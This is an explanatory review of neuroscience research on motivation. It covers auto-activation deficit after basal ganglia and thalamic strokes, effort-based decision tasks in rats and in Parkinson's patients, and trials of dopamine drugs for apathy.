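*Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes an even wider gap between tests in a 78-year-old woman who had strokes in both thalami and the right putamen. Seven months later, she solved 31 of the 36 problems in an easier version of Raven's matrices, which put her at the 95th percentile. On the Wisconsin test, she did not complete a single rule in 64 cards. Her thinking was also unsound outside the tests. She lived in a nursing home but said she got up at six to make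 breakfast for her two children, and she spoke of her husband, dead for 18 years, as if he were alive.

The difference between the two tests resembles the difference between prompted and unprompted behavior. Raven's matrices give the patient a complete problem and a set of possible answers. In the Wisconsin test, the patient has to come up with a rule, try it, and drop it if the examiner says "wrong". A person who seldom has a thought unprompted might fail because they come up with too few ideas, even if their reasoning is intact. Alternatively, the damage may also have harmed executive function, through circuits close to the ones for drive.

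People with auto-activation deficit often do poorly on executive tests, but not always. *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) describes two patients with strokes in both thalami and the midbrain who had no formal impairment on neuropsychological testing. Before their strokes they had been physically and emotionally active. Afterward they needed so much outside direction, and showed so little feeling, that their doctors compared them to robots.

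### LD, who regained his drive but not his planning

Patient LD provides the most complete set of scores. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years. He was 26, had eight years of schooling and worked as a kitchen aide when a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. After 15 days in a coma, he woke without any drive. He did not speak or act unless someone stimulated him, and when asked directly, he said his mind was completely empty. He thought he might still feel something in an exceptionally intense situation, but his doctors never managed to provoke any sign of feeling. Several drugs, including levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, did not reduce his inertia. Dopamine treatment did help another patient, K.D.

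Four months after the overdose, the examiners could not complete the tests because LD lacked initiative. They completed them at 15 and 36 months. The second column below gives the normal average and spread for each test.

| Test | Normal | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced from a starting letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
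| Learned words recalled without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Learned words recalled with or without cues | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Wisconsin test (modified), rules found | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stroop test, conflicting colors named | 45 ± 10 | 16 | 29 |

Between these two examinations, LD's scores for loss of drive and for emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He now chose films to watch and went shopping regularly. He reported more feelings and thoughts and said he had begun to dream again. But he still depended on others to plan and carry out anything complicated, and a rating of his practical activity improved by only 15%.

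The Raven's score of 99 is the most important evidence about LD's intelligence. He obtained it while his drive was still badly impaired, and the test draws mainly on fluid intelligence, so earlier learning cannot explain it. The later fall to 92 is less than half a standard deviation and may not be meaningful. His verbal IQ was low, but he had left school early, and there is no score from before the overdose to show how much he had lost.

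"Preserved intelligence" would still be a misleading summary of LD's condition. Riveros and colleagues describe a reduced global cognitive capacity, and he scored well below normal on memory and executive tests. A second card-sorting test shows the limits of prompting. When the examiner told him explicitly how to sort the cards, he scored 24 at both examinations, where 23 is normal. But when the examiner sorted the cards and LD had only to name the rule, he scored 2 and then 3, where 14 is normal. If his only problem had been a failure to start, he should have done much better when someone else sorted the cards.

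The recovery of his drive supports the same conclusion. If low drive had caused his poor executive scores, they should have risen toward normal as his drive returned, and most did not. However, the number of words he could produce beginning with a given letter tripled, and his Stroop score nearly doubled, though both stayed below average. The comparison is also uneven, because the 75% comes from a clinical rating scale and the other figures come from performance tests.

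### A salesman whose inertia outlasted his confusion

*Loss of psychic self-activation after paramedian bithalamic infarction* (Engelborghs, 2000) describes a second man, who had strokes in the middle of both thalami after an X-ray examination of his heart's arteries. Habib, who retells the case at length, adds that the patient was 58 and had been a successful traveling salesman. He fell into a coma, and when he woke he had no interest in his business, his visitors or the presents they brought. Each morning he stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get up. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day.

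At first his memory and abstract reasoning were also impaired. According to Habib, both gradually recovered over the first 12 months, while the inertia did not change. Engelborghs also reports unchanged inertia, over 18 months of follow-up, but says the other symptoms cleared up early except for a decline in memory. The man's reasoning seems to have recovered without his drive, but his mind as a whole did not return to normal.

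Lasting inertia is common after strokes of this kind. *Functional involvement of the cerebral cortex following paramedian bithalamic infarction* (Nardone, Bergmann and colleagues, 2010) describes a 46-year-old woman whose loss of self-activation was the same at two years as at 13 months. Her memory, already mildly impaired, had worsened slightly.

### An underactive cortex or a broken link

In one of the two main explanations of auto-activation deficit, Laplane held that the basal ganglia normally keep the frontal cortex active, so damage to them leaves the cortex intact but sluggish. On this view, an outside prompt would temporarily activate the cortex. C. Miller Fisher had earlier explained abulia in similar terms, as the failure of a basic activating system.

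Habib thinks the fault is more specific. In his account, the limbic loop, his name for the cingulate loop, turns feeling into action. The amygdala, which attaches emotional value to what a person perceives, sends signals to the lower front part of the striatum, and from there they reach the systems for movement and thought. Habib compares the loops to three gears, with the limbic gear driving the other two. If the limbic gear breaks, the other two are undamaged, but only a demand from outside turns them.

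Several brain scans favor Laplane's explanation. In 1989, his group reported eight patients and measured energy use across the brain in seven of them. The prefrontal cortex was underactive relative to the rest of the brain. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found reduced blood flow on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and LD had reduced flow in the prefrontal cortex on both sides four months after his overdose.

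Nardone and colleagues tested the cortex more directly by applying magnetic pulses over the area that controls the hand. To make their patient's resting hand twitch, they needed pulses at 62% to 64% of the machine's maximum strength, compared with an average of about 46% in ten healthy people. When she tensed the muscle, a pulse also silenced it for about 240 milliseconds instead of the usual 160. Her motor cortex was harder to excite than normal, but she had no trouble moving, and the suggestion that the parts of the frontal lobe concerned with motivation were also harder to excite is a guess.

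Other patients had no sign of an underactive cortex. Blood flow in the police officer's frontal lobes was normal, although it was low in his basal ganglia. De Witte and colleagues found very low flow in both caudates of the 78-year-old woman, more than five standard deviations below average on the left, and no deficit anywhere in the cortex. Her scan is also hard to reconcile with Habib's view that a break in the loop should disturb the stages before and after it, including the frontal one. De Witte and colleagues concluded that damage to the thalami and putamen may be enough by itself to cause the loss of self-activation.

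If, as Habib proposes, the loop has to work on at least one side of the brain, breaking it on both sides should cause the condition even when the breaks are at different points. Habib cites a patient with a stroke in the caudate on one side and damage to the globus pallidus on the other, and a second with much the same combination. A third had a stroke in the right caudate and, several years later, another in the white matter beneath the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. He lost his drive only after the second stroke.

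That sequence is good evidence for a loop, but it doesn't show that the loop carries feeling, since Laplane's activating signal could travel the same route. The rule that both sides must fail also has exceptions. In one series of 25 people with caudate strokes, 15 had abulia, including some with damage on only one side. Habib suggests that abulia from one-sided damage is temporary.

The gear model also implies that prompting should restore action and thought but not emotional expression, because in Habib's scheme emotional expression is the output of the broken loop. LD's blank face fits this prediction, but Laplane's group noted that its patients reacted emotionally when stimulated and then quickly returned to indifference.

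LD's lesions fit the idea that different parts of the basal ganglia have different functions. The damage was worst in the upper part of the putamen and globus pallidus, which belongs to circuits for planning and movement, and most of the lower striatum was spared. Riveros and colleagues propose that the lack of oxygen stunned the lower region without killing it, which would explain why his drive returned but his executive function did not. However, no scan showed the stunned tissue recovering, and nobody repeated the blood-flow scan after he improved. A repeat scan could have helped test Laplane's theory by showing whether his prefrontal cortex had become active again along with his drive.

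They cite a few other patients in support. One, with damage to the lower globus pallidus on both sides, had a behavioral disorder but no executive problems. Another, with damage to the upper part, had executive problems but did not lose self-activation. A third, also with damage to the lower part, kept normal executive functions but felt guilty and hopeless, which sounds more like depression than like the professor's calm.

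A more recent proposal by Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) returns to the upper caudate. It compares the inability to start a thought with freezing of gait, in which people with Parkinson's disease suddenly cannot take a step. They can often walk again when given an outside cue, such as a line on the floor. On this view, patients who cannot start a thought could still have intact wanting but fail to release the next thought, though so far this is more an analogy than a tested theory.

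A general underactivity of the frontal cortex looks like the weaker explanation for the loss of drive. Some patients don't have it, and where it occurs, it may result from the broken loop. It also cannot easily explain why the salesman's reasoning recovered but his initiative did not. It may better explain the failures on card-sorting tests.

*Disconnecting force from money* provides the best experimental support for a broken link. It compared 13 people who had auto-activation deficit and damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides of the brain with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. Everyone squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they chose how hard to squeeze and could win different sums of money depending on their force. Meanwhile, electrodes recorded tiny changes in sweating,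 a sign of emotional arousal.

The two groups responded similarly to instructions, and their skin reacted similarly to the money. But people with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for a large sum than for a small one, and people with auto-activation deficit did not. Because people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic, the similar skin responses do not prove that people with auto-activation deficit had normal feelings about money. An underactive cortex would not easily explain the difference in effort, since it should also have weakened their grip when they squeezed on instruction. The researchers prompted everyone to squeeze in both tasks, so the difficulty in auto-activation deficit went beyond getting started. The size of the reward no longer affected how much effort these patients made.

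## Deciding whether a reward is worth the effort

Researchers can study how rewards affect effort more directly by offering a person a reward for doing some work and letting them refuse. The person has to decide whether the reward is worth the work, which psychologists call effort-based choice. Psychologists developed the basic experiments in rats and found that an animal can keep its appetite for a reward but lose much of its willingness to work for it.

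### Rats that eat but stop working

In the most common experiment, a rat can press a lever five times for a tasty high-carbohydrate pellet or eat as much ordinary lab chow as it likes. Healthy rats mostly press the lever and eat little chow. When researchers deplete or block dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, the rats press much less and eat much more chow (reviewed in Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018, *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*).

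Loss of appetite does not explain the change. Rats that have eaten before the test cut down on both foods, and drugs that suppress appetite reduce lever pressing without increasing chow intake. When both foods are free, the treated rats eat as much in total as before and prefer the pellets just as strongly.

A maze experiment shows that rats with depleted dopamine avoid climbing for food only when there is an easier way to get some. One arm of a T-shaped maze holds four pellets behind a barrier that the rat must climb, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. Rats with depleted dopamine choose the two pellets more often than healthy rats do. If the researchers remove the barrier, the same rats go for the four pellets, so they remember where the larger reward is and still prefer it. If the researchers leave the barrier and empty the other arm, the rats climb, so they are physically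 able to.

These results separate working for food from wanting to eat it, but a rat might eat without enjoying its food. To measure enjoyment, researchers put a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth, so that it does not have to approach anything or decide to drink, and record its facial reactions. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts how such experiments undermined the dominant theory of the 1980s, that dopamine produces pleasure. Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment in which tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine, made rats work less for a strong sugar solution and drink more of a weaker one that was free. The same doses did not dull their reactions to the taste of sugar.

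Other evidence suggests that dopamine does affect pleasure. Rats drinking from a spout lick in bursts, which get shorter if the solution is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that raclopride, a dopamine-blocking drug, also shortens these bursts, as if the sugar had lost some of its appeal. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* offers another possible explanation, that drinking from a spout depends on a rat's willingness to approach and swallow as well as on its enjoyment. Dopamine may still have some effect on pleasure, but if dopamine-blocking drugs simply made food less enjoyable, they should not make rats eat more chow.

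### From an offer to a probability

Researchers describe choices like these with a simple model, in which the value of an offer rises with the reward and falls with the effort. Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, compared several versions on human choices and found that the simplest one worked best:

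value = b + r × reward − c × effort

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−value))

The weights r and c show how strongly reward and effort affect a person's choices, and b is the person's readiness to accept, whatever the offer. The second line is the logistic function, which turns any value into a probability between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives a 50% chance of accepting, a value of 2 gives 88% and a value of −2 gives 12%. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a small change in value affects the probability most when a person is undecided.

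This example uses invented coefficients. The reward is a number of apples, and effort is measured in tenths of a person's maximum grip strength, so 80% counts as 8. For a motivated person on dopamine medication, b is 2, r is 0.5 and c is 0.8. An offer of one apple for a squeeze at 10% of maximum has a value of 2 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, and the person accepts it 85% of the time. Without medication, c rises to 0.95, so effort counts for more. For an apathetic person on medication, b falls to −0.5 and c to 0.5.

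| Offer | Motivated, on medication | Motivated, off medication | Apathetic, on medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 10% effort | 85% | 82% | 38% |
| 12 apples, 10% effort | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 apple, 80% effort | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 12 apples, 80% effort | 83% | 60% | 82% |
| Average of 36 offers | 72% | 65% | 61% |

Among these four offers, going without medication mainly reduces acceptance of the large reward that takes hard work, while apathy mainly reduces acceptance of the small reward that takes almost no effort. The average in the last row covers every combination of six rewards (1 to 15 apples) and six effort levels (10% to 80%) that researchers in Oxford offered to people with Parkinson's disease.

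### Parkinson's patients who refuse small rewards

Apathy affects up to 70% of people with Parkinson's disease and about a quarter of those who have not yet started treatment, according to figures cited in *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues, 2016). It often begins before the movement problems and does not track physical disability. Patients can skip their dopamine medication overnight, so researchers can compare the same person with more and less dopamine.

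Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, tested 39 patients, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people of similar age. On each trial, a screen showed a tree with between 1 and 15 apples, each worth a penny. A bar on the trunk showed how hard the person would have to squeeze a handgrip to get them, relative to their own maximum strength. People who accepted the offer had to reach that force and hold it for a second. Refusing meant waiting for the same length of time, so it did not shorten the task. Everyone saw each of the 36 combinations of reward and effort five times, for a total of 180 trials, and patients did the task both on and off their medication.

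On medication, apathetic patients accepted about 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 points fewer than healthy people. They mainly refused small rewards, even when the effort was low. When the reward was large enough, they accepted hard work as often as the other patients. Medication raised acceptance by 6 points on average, mainly for high-effort, high-reward offers, and its effect did not depend on whether the patient was apathetic. In the invented example, the gaps are 11 points for apathy and 7 for medication, in the same parts of the grid.

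Apathy and a lack of dopamine also differed in their effect on how hard patients squeezed. On medication, patients exceeded the required force by an extra 2.5% of their maximum strength, although their maximum strength did not change and the work felt no easier. Once apathetic patients had accepted an offer, they squeezed as hard as anyone else and did not rate the effort as more demanding.

Movement problems, tiredness and sadness are unlikely explanations for the refusals. Patients with worse movement problems did not accept fewer offers, and acceptance did not fall as the session went on. The apathetic group had higher depression scores, but the groups had similar scores for sad mood, and sadder patients accepted 76% of offers, compared with 75% for less sad patients.

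However, the link between the task and everyday apathy was modest. Acceptance correlated at 0.37 with a rating of how readily patients start things in daily life, so the rating accounts for only about 14% of the variation in acceptance. In the full statistical analysis, apathy had no significant overall effect and mattered only in combination with the size of the reward and the effort.

Refusing a penny saved almost no effort, because the squeeze took only a tenth of a person's strength, and the alternative was to sit and wait. Much of an ordinary day consists of small efforts for small rewards, such as making tea, opening a letter or answering a neighbor. Someone who would still work hard for a large prize could stop doing most of these things. Apathetic patients rated their quality of life at 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for other patients and 8.0 for healthy people.

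### How well the apathetic patients could think

The study excluded anyone with dementia. On the Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination, a screening test scored out of 100, the apathetic patients averaged 89.4, the other patients 93.5 and the healthy people 95.6. On a test of repeating strings of digits, which measures short-term memory, the apathetic patients scored 17.9, slightly better than the other patients at 16.7 but below the healthy people at 20.6.

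The four-point gap on the first test could have arisen by chance, but the apathetic patients' scores varied widely, and some of these patients may have had real difficulties. The test is also designed to detect dementia and is a poor measure of how well a person solves hard problems. The evidence that the apathetic patients understood this particular task is stronger. They adjusted their grip to the force required and succeeded on more than 95% of the offers they accepted, and their decision times varied with the value of the offer, as the other patients' did. They seem to have weighed the offers competently and found fewer of them worthwhile than the other patients did.

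### Patients without apathy

An earlier experiment shows that Parkinson's disease can make small rewards less motivating even in people without clinical apathy. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) gave a similar task to 26 patients without apathy or depression and 26 healthy people. In this version, the apples were worth nothing and the squeezes were much harder, requiring 60% to 110% of maximum strength.

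For each number of apples, the researchers worked out the indifference point, the effort at which a person was equally likely to accept or refuse. In the model above, the value is zero at this point, so the effort equals (b + r × reward) / c. With the invented numbers, the indifference point for six apples is (2 + 3) / 0.8 = 6.25, or about 63% of maximum strength, for a motivated person on medication. Off medication, it falls to about 53%.

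The patients' average indifference point was about 93% of maximum strength on medication and 89% off it. Their maximum strength did not change, so increased strength does not explain their willingness to squeeze harder. For a single apple, medicated patients would squeeze at only up to about 74% of their maximum, compared with 82% for healthy people. For the three largest rewards, medicated patients were willing to work harder than healthy people.

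In both experiments, medication made patients more willing to work. Chong and colleagues found a similar benefit for small and large rewards, whereas Le Heron and colleagues found it mainly for large ones. The range of effort may explain part of this difference, because Chong and colleagues offered no easy squeezes. The results also differ for patients without apathy. In the later experiment, these patients accepted only about 5 percentage points fewer offers than healthy people, a difference that could be due to chance.

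### What the pupils show

A person's pupils widen when they expect a reward, which gives researchers a measure of motivation that does not depend on a decision. Before each trial, Muhammed and colleagues told 40 Parkinson's patients and 31 healthy people of similar age that they could win up to 0, 10 or 50 pence by looking quickly at a target. The computer adjusted the payments to each person's recent speed, so slower people did not earn less. The researchers compared how much the pupils widened for 50 pence and for 0 pence.

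Apathetic patients' pupils responded less to money than other patients' did. Thirty of the patients did the task both on and off medication, and the medication increased the response in both groups. On medication, apathetic patients responded about as much as healthy people, but still less than the other medicated patients. The two groups of patients scored almost the same on a 30-point cognitive screening test, with 27.8 for apathetic patients and 28.2 for the others. Heart recordings during sleep gave no sign that the weaker pupil response came from a general fault in the autonomic nerves.

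Medication made patients' eye movements speed up more for larger rewards, but apathy made no difference. Apathy also didn't affect how hard patients squeezed once they had accepted an offer. It seems to affect how a person responds to the prospect of a reward more than how vigorously they then move.

The choices in the apple task are stronger evidence than the pupil results that apathy and low dopamine are separate problems, because apathy and missed medication changed different decisions. Apathy and low dopamine both reduced the same pupil response, which could reflect either two independent causes or two degrees of one underlying fault.

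A follow-up with 22 patients, *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson’s disease patients with and without apathy* (Muhammed, Ben Yehuda and colleagues, 2021), only partly confirmed these findings. It added trials in which people could win money by keeping their eyes still. Pupils widened for larger rewards whether or not a movement was necessary, so the response does not simply reflect preparation to move. More apathetic patients had weaker responses, but only when they had to move and were on medication. The correlation between apathy and pupil response was −0.47 in that condition, −0.12 when they kept still on medication and −0.09 when they had to move off medication.

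This might mean that apathy disrupts the step from valuing a reward to acting on it, which would fit the idea of a broken link in auto-activation deficit. But only eight of the 22 patients were clinically apathetic, and correlations in such a small group can easily differ this much by chance. Medication also did not strengthen the pupil response overall, although it had in 2016. The researchers suggest that differences in the patients' drugs may explain this, since fewer of them were taking dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine.

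### Depression and the pull of large rewards

Costello and colleagues used the apple task to study depression in 62 people with Parkinson's disease, half of whom were depressed. They also tested 34 people who had depression but not Parkinson's, and 29 healthy people. The 16 kinds of offer ranged from 3 to 12 apples and from 20% to 80% of maximum strength.

Depressed Parkinson's patients accepted fewer offers than patients without depression and gave less weight to reward than any other group. Effort affected their choices about as much as it affected everyone else's. Medication increased the weight that patients without depression gave to reward but had almost no effect on it in those with depression. Across the groups, people who gave less weight to reward also reported less interest and pleasure in life, even after the researchers allowed for other symptoms of depression.

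None of the participants scored in the range that would suggest dementia. The depressed and non-depressed Parkinson's patients had similar scores, 114 and 113, on a reading test used to estimate IQ. This test draws mainly on crystallized intelligence, so it doesn't measure how well they could reason at the time of the study.

Costello and colleagues and Le Heron and colleagues both describe their patients as less motivated by reward, yet the two groups of patients behaved differently. Apathetic patients differed from others mainly when the reward was small, and that gap closed as the reward grew, while the gap between depressed patients and others widened. In the invented example, lowering the weight of reward from 0.5 to 0.3 barely changes how often a motivated person accepts one apple for an easy squeeze (from 85% to 82%), but it cuts acceptance of 12 apples for a hard squeeze from 83%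 to 31%. A lower weight on reward therefore fits the depressed patients better than the apathetic ones, whose choices look more like a reluctance to engage unless the reward is large.

Symptoms in the two samples overlap too much to treat these patterns as characteristic of two distinct illnesses. The depressed patients were also much more apathetic than the other Parkinson's patients, and Le Heron and colleagues' apathetic patients had more symptoms of depression. The depression study offered no reward smaller than three apples, so it could not show how patients would have responded to one.

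### Why dopamine is only part of the explanation

Medication might make effort seem less of a deterrent or rewards more attractive, and the invented example shows how hard it can be to tell which. Suppose that being off medication lowers the weight of reward from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of raising the weight of effort. The four offers in the table then have acceptance rates of 83%, 100%, 2% and 60%, almost exactly the same as before. Costello and colleagues found that medication changed the weight of reward but not of effort, whereas in Le Heron and colleagues' analysis its effect depended on the level of effort.

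Work on animals has not settled the question either. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from monkeys in which dopamine cells responded more to the expected reward than to the coming effort. Cells that release norepinephrine, another chemical messenger, became more active as the monkeys made more effort. These findings fit a rival theory that dopamine mainly conveys how good a future reward will be.

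Researchers are also unsure whether apathy changes the weight of reward, the weight of effort or a person's general readiness to say yes. In *Amotivation associated with altered latent effort‐based decision‐making processes*, Morris, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave the apple task to 52 people with Parkinson's disease, 37 with Alzheimer's disease and 21 healthy people. They analyzed choices and reaction times with a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence toward "yes" or "no". Less motivated people built up evidence more slowly and started closer to "no", even after the researchers adjusted for age and cognitive ability. Starting closer to "no" resembles the low value of b in the invented example.

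By contrast, *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* found that more apathetic people gave too much weight to effort when choosing between everyday activities. Le Heron and colleagues had found that effort affected apathetic patients' choices less than other patients'. The older adults' apathy was milder than the earlier patients', and choosing between real activities may involve kinds of effort that a squeezing task does not measure.

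Dopamine may still contribute to apathy. Le Heron and colleagues' review of brain imaging cites evidence that apathetic Parkinson's patients have unusually low dopamine binding in the striatum at diagnosis, before any treatment. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a study in which unmedicated patients with early Parkinson's squeezed less hard than healthy people, particularly for small rewards. The reduction was greatest in those who had lost more dopamine terminals in the putamen. A patient's usual medication may not fully compensate for these losses, and skipping it overnight does not reproduce the effects of years of degeneration.

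Other chemical systems probably matter. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that a week of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made motivated Parkinson's patients more willing to make an effort but apathetic patients less willing.

These data suggest that low motivation has at least two separable causes. When patients without apathy miss their medication, they still accept small rewards that take little effort, but they turn down more of the large ones that require hard work. Apathetic patients who have taken their medication will work hard for a large reward but refuse small ones that take almost no effort. Extra dopamine should therefore help people who avoid hard work more than people who are no longer motivated by small rewards.

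## When drugs restore motivation

Dopamine drugs have restored motivation in a few people with severe apathy. One of the best-documented cases is KD, a man who became apathetic after two small strokes. Adam, Leff and colleagues tested him before treatment, on each of two drugs, and during a break between them (*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, 2013).

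### A man who could not be bothered

KD was 41 when strokes damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but his friends told him he had become boring. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but now he gave short answers and never asked questions. He lost his job and then did not get around to claiming unemployment benefit. After moving to a new apartment, he left his music system in pieces because he "couldn't be bothered", although he had been an enthusiast. He spent most days at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

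KD scored 8 out of 12 on the parts of an apathy questionnaire that cover initiative and interest, where anything above 4 is abnormal. He knew he had changed but showed little concern. He scored below the depressed range on three depression scales. His verbal and nonverbal IQ were in the normal range, though Adam and colleagues give no figures. Three neurologists examined him and found nothing wrong with his movements.

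A scan also showed that the nerve endings supplying dopamine to KD's caudate and putamen were intact. He did not seem to be short of dopamine, which makes his response to dopamine drugs harder to explain.

### The traffic-light task

KD and 19 healthy men of about the same age played a game with their eyes. Each person stared at a red light that turned amber and then green. At green, they had to look at a target to one side as quickly as possible. The amber light lasted about three-quarters of a second, but the exact time varied, so nobody could predict the green light perfectly. A look that came t milliseconds after green earned

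reward = 150 × e^(−t/100) pence

A look that came before green cost a fine of 10p, however early it was.

The reward shrinks quickly after the light turns green. Planning and starting an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds, so a person who waits to see green cannot earn much more than 20p. Healthy men who waited typically moved their eyes about 280 milliseconds after green, which pays about 9p. To earn more, a person has to start planning the movement during amber and hope the light turns green before their eyes move. The healthy men's successful gambles clustered around 63 milliseconds after green, which pays about 80p.

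If a good guess pays 80p, a bad one costs 10p and waiting pays 9p, guessing is worthwhile for anyone who is right more than about one time in five. The healthy men were right about half the time. They guessed on 42% of trials, and more often as the session went on.

KD almost always waited. He moved early on only 8% of trials, and most of those were false starts. He showed no sign of changing his approach over 500 trials. He differed from healthy men in that he hardly ever tried for the large rewards, although many of them earned about as little as he did.

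A second task had no fines. A target appeared on the left or the right, and quick looks earned money on one side only. The paid side switched without warning every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy men looked toward the paid side 13 milliseconds faster on average, but KD was equally fast in both directions.

### KD on and off dopamine drugs

An hour after a single dose of levodopa, KD began to gamble. He looked early in 14% of the first hundred trials and 43% of the last hundred, and he made about four good guesses for every false start. The same dose did not significantly change the performance of 12 healthy people, who did not know whether they had taken levodopa or a placebo.

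KD then took levodopa every day for several months, and his apathy improved moderately. His doctors hoped for a better response, so they gradually stopped the levodopa, left him without medication for four weeks, and then started ropinirole, a dopamine agonist that acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Good guesses | False starts | Winnings per trial | Head start toward the paid side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
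| Healthy men | 21% | 21% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 2% | 6% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD on levodopa | 24% | 10% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD off drugs | few | few | 14p | not significant |
| KD on ropinirole | 27% | 18% | 27p | 25 ms |

On ropinirole, KD won as much as the best of the healthy men. In daily life, he also talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what was going on around him, and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, which is within the normal range.

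Practice explains some of KD's improvement in the tasks, because his eye movements remained faster after he stopped taking levodopa than they had been before treatment. But practice should have made him faster in both directions, and on levodopa he became faster only toward the rewarded side and slightly slower toward the other. He also stopped gambling when he came off the drug, even though he had played the game many times by then.

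Fear of the fine, rather than indifference to the money, might explain KD's results on the first task, but it cannot explain his results on the second, where he had nothing to lose. A learning problem is harder to rule out. KD may not have worked out that guessing earned more money, and dopamine helps people learn from rewards. Adam and colleagues doubt that learning is the whole explanation, because a person who had learned to guess while on levodopa should have kept doing it for a few weeks without the drug.

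The evidence about KD's daily life is weaker than the evidence about his eyes. He and his doctors knew what he was taking, and hope alone can make a person more active. He was also recovering from a stroke, and he started ropinirole well over a year after it. Adam and colleagues give no apathy score for the four weeks without drugs, so it is unclear whether he became as apathetic as before. His intellect was normal while he was apathetic, but they report no second IQ test to show whether it stayed the same when his motivation returned.

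It is also unclear where the drugs acted. They may have strengthened signals in the undamaged caudate and putamen, in the surviving globus pallidus, or in the prefrontal cortex. KD's strokes did the most damage to the part of the globus pallidus that connects with the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex, regions involved in judging what a reward is worth. The location of the damage may matter, since levodopa did not help LD, whose damage was worst in the circuits for planning and movement.

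### Apathy after deep brain stimulation

Many people with Parkinson's disease go through something like KD's experiment in reverse. Surgeons place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia, and a steady current relieves the movement symptoms. Doctors can then sharply reduce the dose of dopamine drugs. Some patients move better than they have in years but lose interest in doing anything.

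Thobois, Ardouin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-motor dopamine withdrawal syndrome after surgery for Parkinson's disease*, followed 63 patients for a year after the surgery. None had been apathetic or demented beforehand. Within a month of the operation, doctors had cut their dopamine drugs by an average of 82%. Apathy developed in 34 patients, typically after about five months, and half of them had recovered by the end of the year. Seventeen patients became depressed for a time, and all but one also became apathetic.

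The patients who became apathetic had done as well as the others on a dementia scale before surgery (139 out of 144 in both groups). Their movement had been no worse, and their doctors had not cut their drugs more than the other patients' drugs. However, their mood and anxiety had varied more between doses. Thobois and colleagues suspected that these patients had already lost more of the dopamine supply to the brain's motivation circuits, and that their drugs had been hiding the loss.

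Brain scans of 25 of the patients supported this. The researchers injected a tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors and then gave methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels. The more dopamine a brain can release, the more tracer it displaces. In the caudate and putamen, tracer binding fell by 8.8% in patients without apathy but by only 3% in those with it.

The electrodes may also contribute. Every patient in the study had both stimulation and a large drug cut, so the study could not separate their effects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease*, pooled nine studies and found that apathy scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation after surgery. According to *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology*, a meta-analysis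 found that this kind of increase did not depend on drug reduction.

*Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Béreau, Van Waes and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus made healthy rats less motivated, and the dopamine agonist pramipexole fully reversed the effect. As with KD, a dopamine drug restored motivation that had been lost for a reason other than a dopamine shortage. A good response to such a drug therefore does not prove that a shortage caused the apathy.

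### Trials against placebo

In *Apathy following subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson disease* (2008), Czernecki, Schüpbach and colleagues gave ropinirole to eight patients who had become apathetic after surgery while taking no dopamine drugs. Six weeks later, seven had improved, and the average improvement across the group was 54%. The study had no placebo group.

A randomized trial confirmed that a dopamine agonist can help such patients. In *Parkinsonian apathy responds to dopaminergic stimulation of D2/D3 receptors with piribedil* (2013), Thobois and colleagues gave piribedil or a placebo to 37 people with apathy after surgery. After 12 weeks, apathy scores had fallen by 34.6% on piribedil but only 3.2% on placebo. The trial was small, and 12 people dropped out.

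Rotigotine, another dopamine agonist, did not work in a larger trial. Hauser, Slawek and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of rotigotine transdermal patch for the treatment of apathy*, randomized 122 apathetic people with Parkinson's disease to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. They had planned to recruit more than 450, but stopped when an early analysis showed almost no chance of success. Patients' own ratings of their apathy, on a 42-point scale, differed from placebo by less than a quarter of a point at either dose. Yet the drug clearly improved movement and everyday activities, and the investigators' ratings of mood and apathy improved too.

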